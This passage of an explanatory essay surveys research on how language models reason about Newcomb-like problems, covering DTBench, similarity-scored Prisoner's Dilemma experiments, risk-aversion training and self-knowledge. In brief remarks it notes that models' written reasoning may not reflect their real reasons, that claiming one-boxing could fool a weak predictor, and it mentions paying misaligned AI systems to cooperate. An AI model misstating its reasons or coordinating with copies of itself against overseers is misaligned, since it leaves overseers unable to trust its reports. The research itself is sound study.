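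Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail. The 20% detection rate and the 99.86% accuracy with which Leo must read his craving measure different things, but nothing here suggests that models are near that standard. Researchers also still disagree about what these abilities are. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites one paper whose title calls the ability "content-agnostic" and another called *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*.

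### What a model can work out, and what it endorses

A language model, like a philosophy student, can explain what CDT recommends without being a causal decision theorist. DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, therefore tests knowledge and attitudes separately. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released an early version in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, each checked by a second expert. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answers.

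In August, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions in the first group, compared with 40% for random guessing. So the best models can work out what follows in Newcomb-like problems, including those where they face near-copies of themselves or someone who accurately predicts them, but this doesn't determine what they will do.

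Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 as finding the same trend. But agreeing with EDT's answers doesn't show that a model follows EDT, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

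The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports a less formal test from June 2025. Its author asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whether they would take one box or two. All nine said they would take one, although the Mistral model did so only after the author insisted on an answer.

The author considers whether the models were repeating what they had read. Philosophers lean towards two boxes, but in a 2013 survey of the online rationalist community, whose forum has discussed the problem at length, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two. Training text could therefore push a model either way. He also notes that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that claiming to favour one-boxing is a good way to fool a weak predictor. In a small pilot, cooperation with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma was less popular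 than one-boxing, though the two problems have the same structure.

### What models choose as the correlation changes

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers at each setting. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

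| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and reaches always at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts throughout, with a slow rise |

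The first row shows the pattern one would expect from an evidential agent that treats the score as the strength of the correlation. Under its usual assumptions, CDT would recommend defecting at every score.

The score at which an evidential agent should switch from confessing to staying silent depends on how it interprets the score. Suppose the score is the probability that the partner makes the same choice. With Schwarz's prison terms, silence is then better above two-thirds if the partner otherwise does the opposite, and above 43% if the partner otherwise confesses. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the models' written reasoning, the second more often.

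They also propose an equilibrium concept to describe this behaviour. A shared strategy is stable if no player gains by switching, assuming that each other player also switches with a probability equal to the similarity. At zero similarity this is a Nash equilibrium. At 100%, where the players are exact copies, the stable strategy is whichever is best for all of them. With Schwarz's prison terms, confessing is stable up to a similarity of 43% and silence is stable from 20%. Between those values both are stable, and the outcome depends on where the players start, as it did for the agent facing the Nice Demon.

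The models' reasoning suggests that they weren't simply being kind. Another model sorted the reasoning by type and found that maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. The idea that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning doesn't always mention what influenced its answer.

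Some results fit no decision theory well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that reflected only random noise, although EDT gives no reason to act on a score known to be noise. These models may have been reacting partly to the mention of similarity, or to the suggestion that cooperation was expected.

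### What an observer can infer from the choice

A model that takes both boxes may be following CDT, or EDT with enough self-knowledge. Its stated reasons can't show which, because a model trained on the literature can give the argument for two-boxing from either theory.

The natural remedy is to keep the million fixed and vary the amount in the transparent box, which sets the threshold that a residual correlation has to exceed. If a model follows EDT, values money in proportion to the amount, and switches from one box to both when the transparent box holds more than $5,000, the residual correlation would be 0.005. If the residual correlation is exactly zero, however, no choice of amounts can distinguish an evidential model from a causal one.

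The assumption about money matters a great deal. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to be averse to risk, in the hope that people could one day pay misaligned but cautious AI systems to cooperate. The target utility function was −e^(−0.01x) for x dollars. It gives $0 a utility of −1, $1,000 about −0.00005 and $1 million practically zero, so $1,000 is nearly as good as $1 million.

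Suppose an evidential agent with this utility has no self-knowledge and faces a predictor who is right 9 times in 10. Taking one box is worth 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. Taking both is worth about 0.9 × (−0.00005), which is almost zero. So the agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent would, even though its choice is strong evidence about the prediction. It would take one box only if the transparent box held less than about $220.

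| Agent | Gap its choice makes to the chance of the million | Takes one box if the transparent box holds less than |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, values money in proportion | 0.8 | $800,000 |
| EDT, risk-averse as above | 0.8 | $220 |
| EDT, values money in proportion, knows itself well | 0.00022 | $220 |
| CDT | Irrelevant | Never |

An observer who saw a model switch at $220, and assumed that it valued money linearly, would conclude that it had remarkable self-knowledge, though it might have none. Dhoot and colleagues included questions on one-boxing and DTBench among their checks for side effects of the training. This seems wise, because such training could move a model's answers towards two-boxing without changing its decision rule or its self-knowledge.

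The obvious way to predict a language model's choice in Newcomb's problem is to run a copy of it on the same question. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that CDT then recommends taking one box, because the model can't tell whether it is the copy or the original. If it is the copy, taking one box puts the million in the opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. If both are equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box rather than two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that the copy cares about what the original wins, but a model could well care about that.

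So one-boxing doesn't prove that a model follows EDT. Varying the predictor's accuracy may distinguish EDT from CDT better than varying the money. The same paper calculates that one-boxing's advantage over two-boxing shrinks under EDT as the predictor becomes less accurate, but stays constant under CDT as long as the prediction comes from a simulation.

Perfect correlation is also informative because, as Skyrms's Nice Demon showed, self-knowledge can't remove the correlation if a model is certain that the other player will make the same choice. An evidential model that hasn't adopted a ratifiability test should then cooperate, and a causal one should defect. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore the clearest candidate for a causal agent in Kundu's experiment. It defected at a score of 100%, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't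 influence. The inference still depends on whether the model believed the score. Ten answers is also a small sample, since a model that cooperated a quarter of the time would defect ten times in a row about one time in eighteen.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither rule. An evidential agent shouldn't stop cooperating as the correlation approaches certainty, and a causal agent shouldn't have started.

### Measuring both in the same model

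None of these studies measured both how well a model knows the causes of its choices and how the same model chooses in Newcomb-like problems, though two come close. Binder and colleagues tested whether training models to predict themselves also made them better at coordinating with copies of themselves, and saw no clear improvement. Kundu and colleagues let models judge their own similarity to another player by reading its reasoning. The models consistently judged themselves highly similar, and they cooperated more consistently than when they were given similarity scores. Here a belief about oneself affected a Newcomb-like choice, but the study didn't measure whether that belief was accurate or whether the model knew why it chose as it did.

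Plunkett's method suggests a way to do both. Researchers could train hidden preferences into a model and then offer it a problem like the one facing Demski's robots, in which whether the outcome is good or bad depends on the model's preferences. They would measure how accurately the model reports its preferences and whether it forgoes a harmless gain. Then they would train it to report more accurately and offer the problem again.

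Suppose training improved a model's self-knowledge and so reduced the residual correlation from 0.4 to 0.2, and researchers had set the gain at 0.3 of the stake. An evidential model would forgo the gain before training and take it afterwards, while a causal model would take it both times. Changing the model's self-knowledge would therefore let researchers tell the two rules apart, even though both models take the gain after training.

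For this experiment, the researchers would need to know the model's utilities, which fine-tuning makes easier but doesn't guarantee. The model would also have to use its self-knowledge when choosing, perhaps by stating its preferences in its reasoning before it answers. And the training might affect choices in some other way. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four models for risk aversion, all four also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. A comparison group, trained for just as long on reports about somebody else's preferences, would show how much of any change came from self-knowledge.
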